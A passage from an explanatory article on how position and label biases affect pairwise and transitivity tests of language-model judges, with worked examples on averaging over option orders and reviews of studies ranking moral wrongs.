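The logistic function has the property that $\sigma(-x) = 1 - \sigma(x)$, so $\sigma(g-d)$ equals $1 - \sigma(d-g)$. The average of the two probabilities, $\bar P_{AB}$, therefore satisfies

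$$\bar P_{AB} - \tfrac12 = \tfrac12\left[\sigma(g+d) - \sigma(d-g)\right]$$

Since $\sigma$ is increasing, the right-hand side is positive exactly when $g + d > d - g$, that is, when $g > 0$. So A wins the average exactly when A has the higher score, however strong the pull is and whichever line it favors.

The pull can differ between pairs, as long as it is equally strong in both orders of each pair. Every averaged majority then agrees with the scores, so the verdicts can't form a cycle. If the pull is also the same for every pair, the average rises steadily with the gap between scores, and the rates also satisfy strong stochastic transitivity.

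All of this assumes that the researcher swaps the acts but keeps "1" on the top line, so that averaging the two orders cancels both the position and label biases. If each act keeps its label when it moves, averaging cancels only the position bias.

### A strong pull hides small gaps

Averaging the two orders finds the right winner but understates the margin. Suppose two acts differ by 0.2 and the pull toward the first option is 2. The model picks the more serious act 90% of the time when it comes first and 14% when it comes second, for an average of 52%. Without the pull, the model would pick that act 55% of the time.

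This difference matters when a researcher estimates the rates from sampled replies. To show at the usual 95% level that the rate is above one half, they would need about 920 replies, split equally between the orders, compared with about 380 without the pull.

Averaging the log-odds instead of the probabilities avoids the problem. The log-odds are 2.2 in one order and −1.8 in the other, and their mean is 0.2, exactly the gap in scores. This method works well with first-token probabilities but badly with a handful of sampled replies, because an option that wins ten times out of ten has infinite log-odds.

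*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* shows how large this flattening can be. In the experiments it reanalyzes, five language models chose between a person's and a model's description of the same product, research paper or film, and saw each pair in both orders. Across the 27 runs for which the original researchers recorded the chosen position, the models picked the first text between 10.9% and 92.3% of the time. Dropping the items where the choice depended on order changed a run's preference for model-written text by 14.5 percentage points on average, and by 42.4 points in one run.

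Averaging also flattened some runs more than others. When Llama 3.1 70B judged its own product descriptions against human ones, it chose its own 19.5 percentage points less often than the average in the comparison runs. But order decided 72% of the items in that run and only 26% in the others, so averaging pushed its rate much closer to one half. Among the items with the same choice in both orders, it chose its own 1.9 points more often than the comparison average. A researcher who compares averaged rates, and not just winners, can therefore mistake a difference in position bias for a difference in preference.

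The reanalysis recommends recording the position of every choice and including it in the statistical model rather than removing the affected items. That seems right, though the effect of position may have to be estimated again for each run. GPT-3.5 chose the first option 11% of the time in one run of a film test and 49% of the time in another run of the same test that day.

### When the pull is unequal

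The proof assumes that the pull is equally strong in both orders of a pair. A researcher can't check this from the pair's own answers, because any two log-odds can be split into a gap (their mean) and an equal pull (half their difference), even when the actual pulls differ in strength.

Averaging can fail if the pull toward the first line depends on which act is there. Reading about the teenager's curfew first might, for instance, make the question seem to be about family rules. Say the pull is 2 when the late return comes first, but 0.4 when the cheating or the squirrel does. The model then picks the cheating over the late return 73% of the time when the cheating comes first and 20% when it comes second. The average is 46%, so the late return now counts as worse.

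In general, if $d_A$ is the pull when A comes first and $d_B$ is the pull when B does, A wins the average exactly when

$$\theta_A + \frac{d_A}{2} > \theta_B + \frac{d_B}{2}$$

Averaging has added half of each act's own pull to its score. The late return moves from 0 to 1.0, the cheating from 0.6 to 0.8 and the squirrel from 1.2 to 1.4. The ranking is wrong but transitive, so the researcher could not detect the error from the averaged verdicts.

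Fitting a separate order term for each act doesn't settle the ranking either, because the same answers fit equally well if the strength of the pull depends on the act in second place. The scores would then be 2 for the late return, 1.6 for the squirrel and 1.0 for the cheating, which would make the late return the worst of the three. Choosing between these explanations requires some basis other than the answers themselves.

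The pull can also be equally strong in both orders of a pair but differ between pairs. *JEV versus LLMs* and Seo's tests of image judges, described earlier, both suggest this happens. Averaging still identifies the winner of each pair, but the averaged rates can be inconsistent with any set of scores.

Suppose the late return scores 0, the cheating 1 and the squirrel 2. Suppose also that there is no pull in the two pairs whose scores differ by 1, but a pull of 4 when the squirrel is compared with the late return.

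| Pair | Gap | Pull | Averaged rate | Rate without the pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating over late return | 1 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Squirrel over cheating | 1 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Squirrel over late return | 2 | 4 | 0.56 | 0.88 |

There is no cycle and the ranking is correct, but strong stochastic transitivity fails because 0.56 is less than 0.73. The squirrel and the late return are unusual as a pair only in their sensitivity to order, but a researcher might conclude that the model judges them by a different standard. Averaging the log-odds would again recover the gap of 2.

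If the pull is unequal within a pair and specific to that pair, even a cycle can survive averaging. Suppose the scores are again 0, 0.6 and 1.2, and that in the question about the squirrel and the late return, the first line has a pull of 2.6 when it holds the late return and none when it holds the squirrel. Averaged over both orders, the model then picks the late return 52% of the time, which completes a cycle if order has no effect on the other two pairs. Whether to call such an effect a bias or part of the model's judgment is partly a matter of definition, since it depends on both the acts and their order.

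### Average the probabilities, not the verdicts

Researchers can combine answers from both orders by counting verdicts or by averaging probabilities, and the two methods can give different results. In the first example, the model picks whichever act comes first, the cheating or the late return, so counting verdicts gives a tie. The probability that it picks the cheating is 83% when the cheating comes first and 40% when it comes second. Averaging these gives 62%, so the cheating wins. The results differ because averaging takes into account that the model was surer in one order than in the other, while counting verdicts does not.

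Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared the two methods on judgments of chatbots' answers. Llama-3.1-8B reasoned briefly in writing, then answered "better", "worse" or "equal". Combining its final verdicts gave 56.7% accuracy on one benchmark, while averaging its probabilities before taking a verdict gave 73.1%. A tie earned half a point, so much of the gain came from pairs that the first method had left tied.

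In a version without the "equal" option, averaging first also reduced the share of intransitive triads from 23.4% to 4.0% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 2.6% to 0.7% for GPT-4o. However, Wang and colleagues count a triad as intransitive if A beats B but both tie with C. Combining verdicts produces many ties, so some of the 23.4% were probably triads of this kind and not cycles.

A researcher who sees only written answers can get much of the same benefit by sampling several replies in each order and averaging the two rates at which the model picks a given option.

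### What happened in practice

Xu and colleagues ran the most detailed test of order and transitivity together. They had GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo compare the quality of chatbots' answers to 805 instructions, not the morality of acts. They asked each question twice in each order and averaged the probabilities.

They tested four triads of chatbots, ranging from one whose members clearly differed in ability to one whose members were similar. They counted any averaged rate from 0.475 to 0.525 as a tie, so a triad could be non-transitive because of ties as well as cycles. They also reported results without this rule, where only cycles made a triad non-transitive.

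| Chatbots in the triad | GPT-4-Turbo, with ties | GPT-4-Turbo, cycles only | GPT-3.5-Turbo, with ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, cycles only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All clearly different | 3.98% | 0.25% | 21.37% | 1.12% |
| One strong, two similar | 5.96% | 1.24% | 22.48% | 0.25% |
| Two similar, one weak | 3.98% | 0.99% | 22.86% | 1.86% |
| All similar | 8.45% | 2.86% | 20.87% | 1.99% |

GPT-4-Turbo was less transitive when the chatbots were similar, as we would expect when comparisons are close. GPT-3.5-Turbo was non-transitive on about a fifth of the instructions in every triad, but hardly any of these cases were cycles.

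#### Position difference

Xu and colleagues measured the effect of order by adding up, over the three pairs, how much the choice probability changed when the two answers swapped places. This "position difference" ranges from 0, where order has no effect, to 3. GPT-4-Turbo's non-transitivity increased with the position difference.

That fits the idea that position bias causes cycles, but there are two other reasons to expect the same pattern. Close comparisons are more sensitive to order and also more likely to form cycles, whether or not one causes the other. And a pair that goes from 95% in one order to 5% in the other averages to exactly 50%, which the tie rule can turn into a violation.

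#### Both orders against random order

Comparing methods on the same instructions gives better evidence. For GPT-4-Turbo, the 17% to 44% reduction from using both orders, mentioned earlier, was smallest for the three similar chatbots, where violations were most common.

Averaging over both orders slightly increased non-transitivity for GPT-3.5-Turbo, which mostly chose answers by their position. With a random order, its probabilities were usually near 0 or 1. After averaging, they clustered around one half, which produced many ties.

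Averaging can add violations under such a rule. For example, if three acts have scores of 0, 0.2 and 0.4 and the pull is 2, the averaged rates are 52%, 52% and 54%, which put the acts in the right order. But the rule counts the two close pairs as ties and the widest pair as a win, and it treats that combination as non-transitive. The increase for GPT-3.5-Turbo therefore probably reflects the tie rule more than averaging.

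GPT-3.5-Turbo could have had a low rate of actual cycles without judging quality well. Xu and colleagues suggest that once the position bias canceled out, other fixed biases, such as a preference for longer answers, decided the outcome. Choosing by length puts answers in a consistent order, so the verdicts are transitive. The same could happen with moral questions if a model tends to pick the longer description.

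#### Violations without an order flip

Some violations of transitivity remained even when swapping the order of the answers changed none of the three verdicts. When it compared the three similar chatbots, GPT-4-Turbo gave the same verdict in both orders on all three pairs for 217 of the 805 instructions. Its verdicts were non-transitive for one of those 217 instructions and for 67 of the other 588.

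| Type of question | Instructions with no order flip | Violations among them | Violations among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 217 | 1 | 67 |
| With a checklist | 227 | 0 | 64 |
| With written reasoning | 301 | 1 | 152 |
| Reasoning and a checklist | 268 | 5 | 172 |
| Reasoning, with ties allowed | 210 | 5 | 139 |
| Reasoning, a checklist and ties allowed | 181 | 10 | 183 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that position bias isn't the only cause, and that the judge may use different criteria for different pairs. The logic is sound, but one case in 217 is weak evidence. The counts are higher for prompts with reasoning, and highest for those that also allowed ties. Order-proof triads also tend to have wider gaps, and cycles of any kind are rarer when gaps are wide, so the low rate among these triads doesn't show how many cycles position bias caused in the rest.

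#### Whole chatbots instead of single answers

The researchers also averaged the results for each pair of chatbots over all the instructions, which is different from averaging over orders. These averages contained no cycles among 20 chatbots judged in both orders. When the researchers kept only one randomly chosen answer of the four for each comparison, a cycle appeared in which Qwen1.5-72B-Chat beat Yi-34B-Chat, Yi-34B-Chat beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5-72B-Chat.

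They repeated the random selection 50 times and measured how far the win rates departed from the Bradley–Terry formula. The departure was about a third larger than with the full set of answers. But the random version used a quarter as many answers, so order may not account for all of the difference.

#### A newer model

Averaging also makes a difference for GPT-6 Luna, a model from 2026. *JEV versus LLMs* compared its calibration with that of JEV, a commercial model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers. If a model is well calibrated, answers it gives a probability of 80% are right about 80% of the time. When each question was asked once, Luna was less well calibrated than JEV on all eight reading tasks. On pairs of survey answers, the gap disappeared once the researchers averaged over both orders.

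Luna's probabilities tend to be extreme. In a task about political parties, 74% were below 0.01 or above 0.99. Averaging moves such a probability toward the middle whenever the two orders disagree. This helps correct an overconfident model, but it would make a model's probabilities less accurate if they were already accurate.

### Crossing order with everything else

Researchers may need to balance other features besides order. Brucks and Toubia (2025), in *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models*, varied five features at once. They gave GPT-4 a reference set of items, such as five countries, and asked which of two other sets was closer to it. The prompts used letters or symbols as labels, put the labels in either order, put the sets in either order, asked for the "closer" or the "farther" set, and did or didn't request an explanation. This produced 32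 versions of each of the 180 questions.

GPT-4 chose the first option 63% of the time overall, but the size of the pull depended on the other features.

| Feature of the prompt | First option chosen |
|---|---|
| Letters as labels | 53.6% |
| Symbols as labels | 73.4% |
| "Which is closer?" | 70.4% |
| "Which is farther?" | 56.4% |
| No explanation | 67.9% |
| With an explanation | 58.3% |

Using symbols instead of letters reduced the label bias, from 74% for the favored letter to 54% for the favored symbol, but made the position bias much worse. Fixing one bias can therefore worsen another. The difference between "closer" and "farther" also suggests that, in moral tests, an order term estimated from "Which is worse?" may be wrong for "Which is better?"

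Telling models that the order and labels were random didn't remove their position bias. In a second experiment with 64,800 prompts, Brucks and Toubia added a sentence saying this to some of the prompts. GPT-4 still chose the first option 63.8% of the time. In Llama 3.1, the sentence reversed the bias and made it stronger.

Combining all 32 versions did work. The two sets in each question were drawn at random, so neither should win more often overall, and in the combined results one of them received 50.01% of GPT-4's choices and 50.06% of Llama 3.1's. Brucks and Toubia describe these as majority answers, but 180 majority answers can't produce a share of 50.01%, so the figures are probably averages of some other kind.

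A result near 50% shows only that the biases canceled. The researchers point out that coin flips would also give about 50%. They therefore ran another experiment with single words, using a standard measure of word similarity as a rough answer key, and found that combining prompts also improved accuracy. For anyone who can't run the full set of prompts, they recommend balancing at least the order and the labels.

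The seven acts form 21 pairs, and combining the variations in order, labels and polarity gives eight versions of each pair, for the 168 calls in the first table. When the model chooses the squirrel as "better", the researcher records the other act as worse, and then averages the results from the eight versions of each pair.

Canceling the pulls takes only 84 calls. Asking "worse" and "better" in both orders, with "1" always on top, cancels the position and label pulls together. It also cancels a pull toward vivid acts if that pull is equally strong under both questions, as in the earlier snowman example. The other 84 calls show whether a pull comes from the position or the label, and whether it changes with the question. But even all 168 calls can't rule out biases tied to the meaning of the answer, such as the verdict attachment that Huang found in questions about approving and opposing.

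## Does an answer that flips with order express indifference?

If a model picks whichever act comes first, averaging over both orders gives a 50–50 split. That split could mean that the model treats the two acts as equally wrong, or that the question didn't measure anything.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, argue that it usually means indifference. They asked 18 open and five proprietary models which of two states of the world they would prefer, drawing on 500 outcomes such as "You receive a pet parrot". They asked in both orders, usually ten times each, and fitted a Thurstonian model, a relative of Bradley–Terry in which the value of each outcome is a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$:

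$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

Here $P(x \succ y)$ is the probability of choosing $x$ over $y$, and $\Phi$ is an S-shaped curve much like the logistic one. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of triads formed a cycle.

In an appendix, they explain the order flips that remained. The argument has four steps:

1. Flips occur where the model has no confident preference between the options.
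2. On those pairs, a model keeps choosing the same letter, which was mostly "A" for GPT-4o and "B" for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.
3. Counting such pairs as 50–50 makes the fitted utilities better at predicting choices left out of the fit.
4. So always choosing one letter is how a model expresses indifference when the prompt forces it to choose.

When GPT-4o chose between a car and $3,000, it answered "A" in both orders, so its choice changed with the order. It took the money in both orders when the sum was $10,000, and took the car when the sum was $1,000. So a flip on one pair doesn't show that a model has no preferences at all.

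### Do flips mark close calls?

Answers that flip with order mostly do express indifference. The biases Huang found were largest when a model was close to tied between the options, and *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) found something similar on questions with up to 20 options. Reordering the list mostly moved the answer among the few options the model already ranked highest, and did so more often when the model was uncertain.

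But a strong enough order effect can also decide comparisons that aren't close. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, had six models judge which of two school texts was easier to understand. GPT-5.4-mini gave the same verdict in both orders for 66% of the pairs that teachers had rated closest and 96% of those rated furthest apart. For the small model Gemma-3-4B, the figures were 9% and 46%, so its verdict changed with the order on more than half of the pairs rated furthest apart.

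Some of those pairs may have been close for Gemma even though they weren't for teachers. That probably doesn't explain most of the flips, since Gemma's overall ranking correlated at 0.68 with the teachers'. In a model like this, a flip is weak evidence that two options are close.

### Does a model keep to one slot?

Mazeika and colleagues show five randomly chosen low-confidence pairs for each of two models, and report that a model tends to lean the same way across such pairs. Their standard prompt always listed option "A" first, so the model could be favoring either the letter or the position.

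Later results make it less likely that models express "no preference" by always choosing the same position. When GPT-5.4-mini's answer flipped with order, it favored the first text 97% of the time on the school texts but only 3% of the time on student essays.

The position a model favors can also depend on how good the options are. In *Fragile Preferences*, Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025) asked three models to choose between similar résumés and between paint colors for a child's room. The models tended to favor the first option when both were good and the second when both were poor. A model could have a different convention for each kind of question, but it seems simpler to explain the pattern as a side effect of the wording and content.

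### Why a better fit doesn't settle it

The Thurstonian formula has no term for an option's position, so any effect of order counts as error in the fit. Averaging over both orders removes much of that error, whether choosing by position expresses indifference or overrides a weak preference.

Suppose one model is exactly indifferent between the card cheating and the late return, while another judges the cheating worse by 0.2 in log-odds. Both also favor whichever act is listed first by 4 in log-odds. If a researcher samples ten replies in each order, the indifferent model has a 70% chance of naming the first-listed act all 20 times, and the other model has a 69% chance. Averaging would probably improve the fit for both, so the researcher can't use the improvement to tell which model is indifferent.

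Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) prove in *BayesJudge* that forced choices alone can't be used to work out how often a judge would have called a tie. Suppose a model picks the cheating as worse in 60% of forced choices. If the prompt allowed "equal", the model might never use it, or it might answer "equal" 50% of the time, "cheating" 30% and "late return" 20%. In the second case, leaving out the "equal" answers still gives a 60–40 split between "cheating" and "late return".

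Yin and colleagues looked for hidden preferences by changing the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. At temperature 0, a model nearly always gives its most probable answer, and all three models chose by position at least 98% of the time on the color pairs. At temperature 1, answers vary more, and 50 replies in each order showed a statistically significant preference for one color in eight of the 12 cases.

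They call such a preference "fragile" because order can reverse it at temperature 0. They call a preference "robust" if it survives reversing the options. If no preference appears even at temperature 1, they classify the model as indifferent.

The eight cases are evidence against reading every flip as an exact tie. But Yin and colleagues chose pairs in which neither color won consistently, so two thirds isn't an estimate for flips in general. Their test also assumes the pull is equally strong in both orders, since an unequal pull can produce a winner even when the model has no preference. And Mazeika and colleagues sampled at temperature 1, so some fragile preferences could appear in their averages as slightly more than 50%.

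### When "no preference" is one of the answers

If a model chooses by position as a substitute for saying "no preference", then a model that says "no preference" when given that option should choose by position when it isn't. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) ran an experiment close to a test of this prediction in *Randomness, Not Representation*. They were responding to Mazeika and colleagues, who had reported that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries above lives in others.

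Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o about every pair of 11 countries, in both orders. On a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint, it chose "No preference" for 100% of the pairs. On a four-point scale without the midpoint, its answers produced a hierarchy of countries. A position bias of equal strength in every pair would have canceled out across the two orders and given every country the same score, so the forced answers must have reflected something besides that bias.

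It is hard to tell which set of answers better reflects how the model values lives. GPT-4o may have learned to say that all lives count equally, regardless of the pattern in its other choices. Khan and colleagues also don't report how many forced answers flipped with option order. But the result shows that a model can say it is indifferent and still not choose by position when forced to pick an option.

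An indifferent model can still choose by slot. When Buchanan and Foster had Qwen 3 and Gemma 4 choose between identical portfolios, the models strongly favored one slot or label. This supports Mazeika and colleagues' account of what happens at a tie, but it doesn't show that every flip comes from a tie.

### Or does the model have no judgment?

Research on older models supports a less favorable reading. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) gave 43 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, 25 multiple-choice questions from a US census survey, on topics such as sex, health insurance and whether the person had given birth in the past year. All the models had a substantial bias involving the letter "A".

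When the researchers averaged over the possible answer orders, models without instruction training gave every answer to a question about the same probability. People's real answers are often very uneven. For example, most people have not given birth in the past year. Instruction-trained models varied more between questions. But even GPT-4, which came closest to the human data, was nearer to the census than to a uniform split on only six of the 25 questions.

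On this reading, a 50–50 average after removing order effects means that the model had no underlying answer. However, a language model has no sex or health insurance, so uniform answers to questions about them provide little evidence about its moral judgments.

A single pair can't show whether a model is indifferent or has no judgment, because its answers average to 50–50 either way. Its answers to other pairs can help distinguish the two. A model with no judgment on a subject should split evenly on nearly all pairs, whereas an indifferent model should have some ties within an otherwise stable ranking. The larger models in Mazeika and colleagues' study fit the second pattern, since they rarely flipped and their utilities predicted other choices well. Indifference is a less plausible explanation when a model's moral ranking nearly reverses with the order.

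Research since then gives some support to doubts about both readings. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) had models answer survey questions as members of different groups. Reversing the answer scale moved the average answer by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, while simulated liberals and conservatives differed by at most 0.04. (Differences on individual questions could cancel out in those averages.)

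Chawla and colleagues cast doubt on the utility model instead. After they controlled for order, wording and labels, several latent rankings still predicted the choices better than one did. So even if averaging handles the flips correctly, the remaining inconsistency may not be noise around a single ranking.

### Making one act slightly less wrong

Two acts can be equally wrong, or they can be incomparable, meaning neither is worse but they aren't equal. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that some such options are "on a par", a fourth relation beside better, worse and equal. *Preference Reasoning in Matching Procedures* (2017), a work on school admissions, distinguishes more simply between indifference, which is information about equal preference, and incomparability, which is a lack of information. A model may also have no judgment, in which case its answer doesn't depend on the acts.

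Philosophers use the small-improvement test to tell equality from incomparability. Suppose a model changes its answer about whether the cheating or the late return is worse when their order is swapped. The researcher makes the late return slightly less wrong, for example by having the teenager text the parents to apologize, and asks again. If the two acts were exactly equal, the improvement should break the tie, and the model should pick the cheating as worse in both orders. If they were incomparable, the flip could remain.

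| Reading of the flip | Original against improved late return | Cheating against slightly improved late return | Cheating against greatly improved late return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact equality | Original is worse | Cheating is worse | Cheating is worse |
| Incomparability | Original is worse | Can still flip | Cheating is worse |
| Slot overrides a weak preference | Flips if the improvement is smaller than the pull | Flips until the gap exceeds the pull | Cheating is worse |
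| No judgment | Flips | Flips | Flips |

A persistent flip therefore rules out exact equality but doesn't prove incomparability. In the earlier example, the cheating scored 0.6, the late return scored 0, and the act listed first had a pull of 1. Lowering the late return's score by 0.3 leaves the flip in place, because the gap of 0.9 is still smaller than the pull. Lowering it by 0.5 instead widens the gap to 1.1 and removes the flip. The rate for the cheating, averaged over both orders, rises from 62% in the original example to 67% with the first reduction and 71% with the second.

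Comparing the two versions of the late return could help separate incomparability from a slot pull, but a model may find two nearly identical descriptions easier to compare than two different wrongs. Improving the act in several small steps would be more informative. With a slot pull, the averaged log-odds should move at every step, whereas with incomparability they could stay flat over several steps.

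#### Has anyone tried it?

No published study appears to have run this test on moral wrongs. Mazeika and colleagues' example with the car comes close, but the amount of money more than tripled at one step and fell by two thirds at the other. Changes this large could remove the flip under every reading except "no judgment". Offering $3,100 instead of $3,000 would have tested exact equality much better.

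*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) varied a choice more gradually, asking thirty models to choose between a short-term and a long-term option at ten time horizons. Order effects were strongest at horizons of one to five years for most model families, and at 20 to 50 years for Claude models. A model with a single tipping point would be exactly indifferent at only one horizon, so order effects over such wide ranges fit a pull toward one answer position, or incomparable options, better than indifference. But changing the horizon can alter the value of both options, so this wasn't a clean small-improvement test.

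Brocai and Becker's data come closer to the test, although they didn't design their study for this purpose. In some triads, a model consistently ranked one text above another, but its answer flipped with order when it compared either of them with a third. The higher-ranked text acts like an improved version of the lower-ranked one, and the improvement doesn't remove the flip. Such triads made up 3.6% to 29.3% of the total, depending on the model and the type of text.

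If every flip meant that the model valued two texts exactly equally, then two texts that each flip against a third would also be equal to each other, and the model would not consistently prefer one of them. A bias toward one option position easily explains why it sometimes does, because the bias can hide small differences but not larger ones. Brocai and Becker likewise interpret the flips as indecision about texts that are too close to score.

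#### Asking the model directly

A researcher could also offer a separate answer for each kind of uncertainty. *Mind the Gap* (2026) added two answers to a set of moral dilemmas, "Equal" for actions that are equally valid and "Depends" for cases the model can't decide. It left these answers out of the rankings and reported their frequency separately.

Models may not reliably use answers such as "not enough information", though. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) gave four models, including GPT-5.2, information about other people's preferences, then asked questions that the information couldn't settle. When comparing bundles of items, the models nearly always favored the bundle with the best single item, even if it contained only that item and the other bundle had 20. Offering "not enough information" as an answer helped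 Gemini 2.5 Pro on one task, but Claude 4.5 Sonnet then chose that option even when the answer was clear.

These were not the models' own preferences, but a model could also apply a hidden rule when making moral comparisons. If it always judged incomparable acts by their worst consequence, it could give the same verdict in both orders. So a stable answer doesn't prove that the acts are comparable, any more than a flip proves that they are equal.

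### How the reading changes the cycle count

How a researcher interprets a flip affects how many cycles they report. In the running example, only the verdict on the squirrel and the late return stays the same when the order changes.

| Treatment of flipped pairs | Result for the three acts |
|---|---|
| Count them as ties | No cycle, but the cheating ties with both other acts |
| Choose a winner at random | A cycle a quarter of the time |
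| Average the probabilities | The correct ranking |
| Count them as failures | The model fails on two of three pairs |

*Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) allows a "no preference" answer but chooses a winner at random when the two orders disagree. The random choice favors neither option on average, but it can add cycles that were not in the model's stable verdicts.

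Brocai and Becker counted flips as ties and found 0.0% full cycles for every model and type of text. That rule makes cycles much harder to find, because all three verdicts in a cycle must stay the same when the order changes. The inconsistency appeared instead in triads with two ties and one clear winner. *TrustJudge* (2025) counts those triads as a separate failure of transitivity, which makes sense if a tie means equality but not if it means "too close to call".

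Treating flips as ties can also hide real preferences. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) tested whether AI judges favor models from particular families, and the winner changed with the order in 55.4% of comparisons. The scoring rule counted each of these as zero, which removed the effect of judges choosing by position, but also any real preference in more than half of the data.

Ties from other methods can mislead in the same way. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) examined pairs of answers that a model had scored equally when rating them separately, although one was better by a reference standard. When the model compared the two directly, it picked the better answer 78.5% of the time.

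Counting every flip as a failure penalizes a model for changing its answer when two acts may be about equally wrong. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) lists order-sensitive pairs separately from the ranking because averaging would hide that the judge couldn't resolve them. Researchers who rank moral judgments could do the same and also report the averaged probabilities, so that readers can see which verdicts depend on order and whether any preference remains after averaging.

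## A moral transitivity test in both orders, and what averaging did to it

The squirrel, the card game and the missed curfew come from a study that asked five language models to make every moral comparison in both orders. Wasson and colleagues tested whether any ranking of wrongs could explain the models' choices. When they tested each order separately, the rankings were often unstable or missing. When they averaged the answers across the two orders and tested again, four of the five models appeared to have a clear moral hierarchy.

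### Seven principles and six levels of severity

The acts come from a collection of one-sentence stories that psychologists wrote for Moral Foundations Theory, which holds that moral judgment rests on a small number of distinct concerns. Wasson and colleagues used seven: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty and sanctity. Each story describes an act that violates one of them.

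The researchers sorted the stories into six blocks by how wrong people had rated them, with one story per principle in each block. Block 1, the most severe, includes a boy who sets traps to kill stray cats and a man who stops his wife from leaving home. The three acts in the running example are from block 4. In block 6, a woman refuses to stand when a judge enters the courtroom.

Each of the six blocks has 21 pairs, which makes 126 pairs, or 252 prompts per model with both orders. The models had to pick the morally worse situation and reply with only its number. The act shown as "Situation 1" in one order became "Situation 2" in the other, so its position and label changed together, and the study can't separate position bias from label bias.

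Between January and April 2026, Wasson and colleagues queried GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick with reasoning switched off, and read the choice probabilities from the first token. Testing the five models on six blocks in both orders gave 60 sets of 21 probabilities.

### Three tests of a ranking

Wasson and colleagues applied three tests to every set.

- The majority test asks whether some ranking of the seven acts agrees with the model's choice at least half the time in every pair. This is weak stochastic transitivity, so a single cycle among the 35 triads is enough to fail a set.
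- The 90% test asks for a ranking that the model follows at least 90% of the time in every pair.
- The mixture test asks whether the model could be drawing at random from several rankings, so that its answers vary although each ranking is transitive.

The mixture test is the least familiar. If a model draws on many rankings, the rate at which A beats B must equal the total weight of the rankings that put A above B. For three acts, this comes down to one condition, which must hold whichever way the acts are lettered:

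$$0 \le P_{AB} + P_{BC} - P_{AC} \le 1$$

The earlier rates of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.7 give 1.1 here and fail. Rates of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4 give 0.8 and pass, even though they form a cycle. With seven acts, the test requires further conditions, so the researchers used a computer to search for weights on all 5,040 possible rankings of the acts that would reproduce the 21 probabilities.

They included this test partly because some researchers think a model with many users should accommodate several sets of moral commitments instead of one.

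### How many sets passed

| Sets passed, out of 12 per model | Majority test | 90% test | Mixture test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| All 60 sets | 36 | 8 | 13 |

No model passed any test in all 12 sets. But the models passed the majority test 36 times out of 60, far above the 0.24% pass rate expected from random verdicts. In 15 of the 24 sets that failed, only one of the 35 triads formed a cycle. No set had more than five cycles, while random verdicts would produce 8.75 on average.

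The low pass rate on the mixture test is harder to interpret, because a model with very consistent choices can fail it by a tiny margin. If a model picks A over B and B over C 99% of the time each, the test allows A to lose to C at most 2% of the time, so a rate of 3% fails. GPT-5.2 ranked the acts in block 4 identically in both orders and followed that ranking at least 90% of the time in every pair, yet it passed the test in one order and failed it in the other. The paper reports only whether each set passed and doesn't give the numerical tolerance, so some of the 47 failures could be by as little as one percentage point.

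### What changed when the acts swapped places

Wasson and colleagues compared the two orders for each of the 30 combinations of model and block. Order alone determined whether the model passed the majority test in eight combinations, and it determined the result of the mixture test in five. In 26, the ranking or the list of violations changed with the order.

The last figure does not distinguish small changes from large ones. In block 1, GPT-5.2's two rankings differ only in whether the courthouse graffiti is worse than a drunk man's sexual offers in a bar, while Grok's are almost exact opposites. For the 14 of 30 combinations in which both orders gave a ranking, the table shows how many of the 21 verdicts differed between the two published rankings.

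| Model | Blocks with a ranking in both orders | Verdicts that changed, out of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 1, 0, 0, 2, 1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1, 3, 4, 5 | 3, 1, 3, 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4, 5 | 17, 20 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1, 4 | 20, 18 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5 | 20 |

No values fall between 3 and 17. In these blocks, GPT-5.2's and DeepSeek's rankings barely depended on option order, while the other three models' rankings nearly reversed when the order changed.

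Block 4 shows the contrast in full. Each column runs from worst to least bad.

| GPT-5.2, both orders | Gemini, original order | Gemini, reversed order |
|---|---|---|
| Running over a squirrel on purpose | Running over a squirrel on purpose | Ignoring a curfew |
| Eating pizza off a dead body | Eating pizza off a dead body | Holding a bake sale for a husband's rival team |
| Telling a girlfriend to convert | Cheating at cards | Cheating at cards |
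| Cheating at cards | Canceling a blind date on sight | Canceling a blind date on sight |
| Canceling a blind date on sight | Telling a girlfriend to convert | Telling a girlfriend to convert |
| Ignoring a curfew | Ignoring a curfew | Eating pizza off a dead body |
| Holding a bake sale for a husband's rival team | Holding a bake sale for a husband's rival team | Running over a squirrel on purpose |

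Both of Gemini's columns are perfectly transitive, so a researcher who used only one order would have found a tidy ranking either way.

Grok's results for block 1 are an even clearer warning. Its only set that passed all three tests ranks a US ambassador's joke about stupid Americans as the worst act and a man who keeps his wife at home as the least bad. In the original order, Grok ranked the man as the worst and the joke as the least bad.

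#### Did the slots cause the reversals?

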